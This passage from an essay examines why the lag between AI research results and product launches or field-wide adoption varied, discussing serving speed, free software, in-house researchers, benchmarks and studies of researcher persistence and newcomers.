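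When a neural network replaced only one part of a system, older parts stayed in use, as HMMs did in speech recognition and hand-crafted signals did in Google's ranking. Neural translation replaced the whole system, so Google could retire the old system language by language. Replacing one part may lead to an earlier first launch but a later full replacement, though five products may be too few to show a pattern.

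### Speed, free software and company researchers

The computation needed to run a method for users explains some of the delays. Engineers made Google's speech network about eight times faster, the translation network 50 times faster and WaveNet a thousand times faster before or during their launches. They solved the problem within about a year each time, so it seems to have delayed these products by months. Only Transformers in translation took longer.

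A new method can also run faster than the old one. According to Knies, Microsoft's deep network used about 30 percent less processing time than the best GMM systems. Those systems ran over each recording several times, adjusting to the speaker after each pass, and the network didn't need to. The network also made 10 to 20 percent fewer errors, a smaller gain than the one-third cut on Switchboard, where the comparison was with a simpler GMM system.

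Free software probably speeds up researchers more than companies, and it was one reason the WMT teams switched so quickly. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) argue that once many people commit to a type of model, companies build software and chips for it, which makes it easier to use and brings in more people. Their examples are the toolkits TensorFlow and PyTorch, from Google and Facebook, and Nvidia's graphics processors designed for training neural networks.

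If this argument is right, lags should be short for new methods that run on the same tools and long for those that don't. The second part can't be tested with these cases, because every switch since 2012 has been to a neural network.

A field can switch methods quickly even when researchers can't download the new model's weights. Google published BERT's weights within weeks, while OpenAI didn't release those of GPT-3 or GPT-4 and sold access to the models. Yet LLM papers became the majority sooner after InstructGPT than papers on pretrained models did after BERT. Researchers seem to need cheap access to a working model, whether or not they can download it.

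In several of the fastest cases, the people who produced the result worked for the company that launched the product or had close ties to it. Yu and Seide wrote the Switchboard paper and supplied the recogniser. Microsoft's researchers later helped make voice search on Windows phones faster and more accurate, as Knies describes in *DNN Research Improves Bing Voice Search*. Jaitly, Nguyen and two colleagues tested deep networks on thousands of hours of Google's voice searches. Jaitly, the lead author, was at the University of Toronto, and the other three worked at Google.

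Google's photo search drew on a university's result, but according to Rosenberg, the company had its own software for training large networks, from a group that Jeff Dean and Andrew Ng had started.

However, having the researchers in-house wasn't enough to make a company switch quickly. Google invented the Transformer and took up to three years to put half of it into Translate. IBM's researchers invented statistical translation, and another company launched the first widely used version almost 18 years later. Researchers close to a product can help its team hear about a method and trust it sooner, but they can't make the method fast enough to serve or the improvement large enough to justify the work of switching.

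### Benchmarks as a cause

Koch and Peterson offer the most developed explanation of why AI researchers switch methods so quickly. They interviewed researchers, officials and executives, searched archives, and estimated the number of papers on different types of model each year from 1993 to 2018. They argue that before the late 1980s, AI researchers had many theories and no agreed way to choose between them. Benchmarks gave them a single shared standard, predictive accuracy.

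The change began in speech recognition. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed a contest in which teams would test their programs on unseen recordings and the most accurate would win funding. Charles Wayne, also of DARPA, organised the first contest in 1987. A statistical recogniser from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. The next year, with five more teams, the statistical system won clearly. Speech researchers therefore had a nearly decisive result for statistics in 1988, when IBM published its first translation paper, which reported no such win. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which doesn't describe this contest, also credits DARPA's authority and money with helping to move AI from hand-written rules to machine learning.

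For deep learning, Koch and Peterson find that the number of papers on neural networks rose sharply in 2013 while the number on other types of model stayed roughly level, so the other types' share of a fast-growing field shrank. They give several reasons. Neural networks gained more than their rivals from large datasets and graphics processors. Once a field judges papers by accuracy, the safest career choice is to make small improvements to the current best method. Large companies had the data and computing power to keep making networks bigger, and little reason to try anything else.

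In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning carried a stigma and that, without benchmarks such as ImageNet, its acceptance might have taken many more years. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how researchers retrained the main ImageNet networks on ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that matches ImageNet only in size. The accuracy figures changed, but the ranking of the networks stayed the same. A company that saw AlexNet win in 2012 could therefore reasonably expect it to win on its users' photographs too.

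According to the same essay, rankings are less stable when a benchmark combines many tasks, as LLM benchmarks do. Adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the best ones. This may be part of why LLMs have no single decisive result.

Lotfi and colleagues accept much of this history but argue that benchmarks can also delay a switch. The old method has had years of tuning, and a new one looks like a failure if it can't match those results at once. They think this held back neural translation until computers, data and training methods had improved enough for it to beat older methods almost immediately. Support vector machines similarly looked better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the late 1990s, and researchers moved away from neural networks for years.

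The field's benchmark may have delayed neural translation during the 19 years before its launch, but slow computers would have delayed it even without a benchmark, because nobody could have trained Google's 2016 network on 1997 computers.

A later paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarks and large networks as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which favours large networks. Large networks are also hard to understand, so it is harder to judge them without a benchmark. Dotan and Milli similarly argue that ImageNet moved researchers towards tests that use a lot of data and computing power, where deep learning does best. If they are right, some of deep learning's later wins came on tests that its first win had made popular.

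The counts in the individual fields only partly fit Koch and Peterson's account. The 2013 jump was just the start of the rise, since deep learning accounted for under 1 percent of CVPR titles that June and under 4 percent a year later. The fastest switch by researchers came at a contest, WMT, as the account would predict. But the Blizzard Challenge was also a yearly contest, and a hybrid system of the old kind still ranked first for naturalness there a year after WaveNet. OpenAI launched ChatGPT without any benchmark scores.

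Nearly all the cases had some kind of shared benchmark, so having one can't explain why some lags were ten times longer than others. A better test would compare AI with a similar field that had no benchmarks. Koch and Peterson compare AI with its own past, but funding, computers and data changed at the same time.

### The same researchers or new ones

A method can win a majority because researchers switch to it or because newcomers use it from the start. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Honglin Bao, Beichen Lu and Kai Li tracked 5,359 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012, using their papers at those conferences up to 2022. By 2013, these researchers had been publishing for more than ten years on average.

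To measure how far each of them moved, the researchers used a language model that turns a paper's title and abstract into a row of numbers. They compared each person's papers in a given year with that person's earlier ones, and called the similarity "persistence", on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was only 41. They then estimated how persistence went together with citations:

impact(i, t) = β1 P(i, t) + β2 P(i, t) Post(t) + controls + α_i + γ_t

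P(i, t) is the persistence of person i in year t. Impact is the average citation rank of the person's papers, from 0 to 100, among papers at the same conference that year. Post(t) is 1 from 2013 onwards and 0 before. The controls describe the person's co-authors and earlier impact. The terms α_i and γ_t account for fixed differences between people and between years, so the model compares each person with themselves over time.

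Before 2013, persistence made almost no difference to impact. After that, a researcher whose persistence was ten points higher ranked about 1.8 places lower out of 100 in impact, but published about 0.28 more papers a year. The impact penalty was near zero until 2015 and then grew until 2022. That timing makes sense if citations fell only once most other researchers had moved on.

Researchers who had published more the year before were less likely to change direction, as were those in larger teams that had worked together longer. Bao, Lu and Li suggest that successful researchers had the most output to lose. Many teams adapted by bringing in new co-authors.

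The penalty for not switching is modest and not entirely certain. The model explains only about 3 percent of the variation in impact, and about a fifth of the penalty comes from the declining popularity of older topics. Among 926 matched pairs of people with similar records before 2013, the persistent ones published 0.84 more papers a year, but their impact was only about one place lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

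Persistence also doesn't measure who switched to deep learning, since a researcher who had trained neural networks since 2005 and kept doing so would score as persistent, while one who moved from one statistical method to another would score as adaptable. The results are better evidence of how slowly established researchers changed direction than of how many took up deep learning.

Many researchers also stopped publishing at the two conferences. The number in the sample fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 791 in 2013 and 588 in 2015. Some of that fall was to be expected, because the sample includes only people who had published by 2012, and some people always leave for ordinary reasons. Those with fewer papers and citations were more likely to leave. Persistence before 2013 made no clear difference to who left, so there is no sign that the switch pushed out the people most attached to the old methods.

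In speech and language research, more of the authors were newcomers. Mariani and colleagues counted how many authors each year had never published before in any of the 34 conferences and journals they studied. The newcomers' share fell to about 32 percent in 2011, then rose to 43 percent in 2020, when 5,778 of 13,299 authors were new. Only two of the 12 most productive authors over the whole period were also among the 12 most productive from 2016 to 2020.

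The field's growth could account for most of this influx, though the timing also fits deep learning, since 2011 was the year of the Switchboard result. The number of authors doubled between 2015 and 2020, growing about 15 percent a year. If a field has 100 authors one year, 32 of them new, and grows to 115 the next year while 68 again return, the other 47 are new, or 41 percent. This calculation assumes no growth in 2011, so it somewhat overstates the effect of growth. Deep learning may also have caused the growth, by attracting students and money.

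With so many newcomers, a new method could become the majority without any established researcher switching. Suppose 43 percent of authors are new each year, all of them use the new method, and the returning authors are a random selection of the previous year's. The method would have 43 percent of authors in the first year and 43 + 0.57 × 43 = 68 percent in the second. Its share of papers would not match these percentages exactly, because most papers have several authors, and a student's first paper usually has an established researcher as a coauthor. We therefore can't tell from author counts whether the student persuaded the professor to use the new method or the professor hired the student to work on it.
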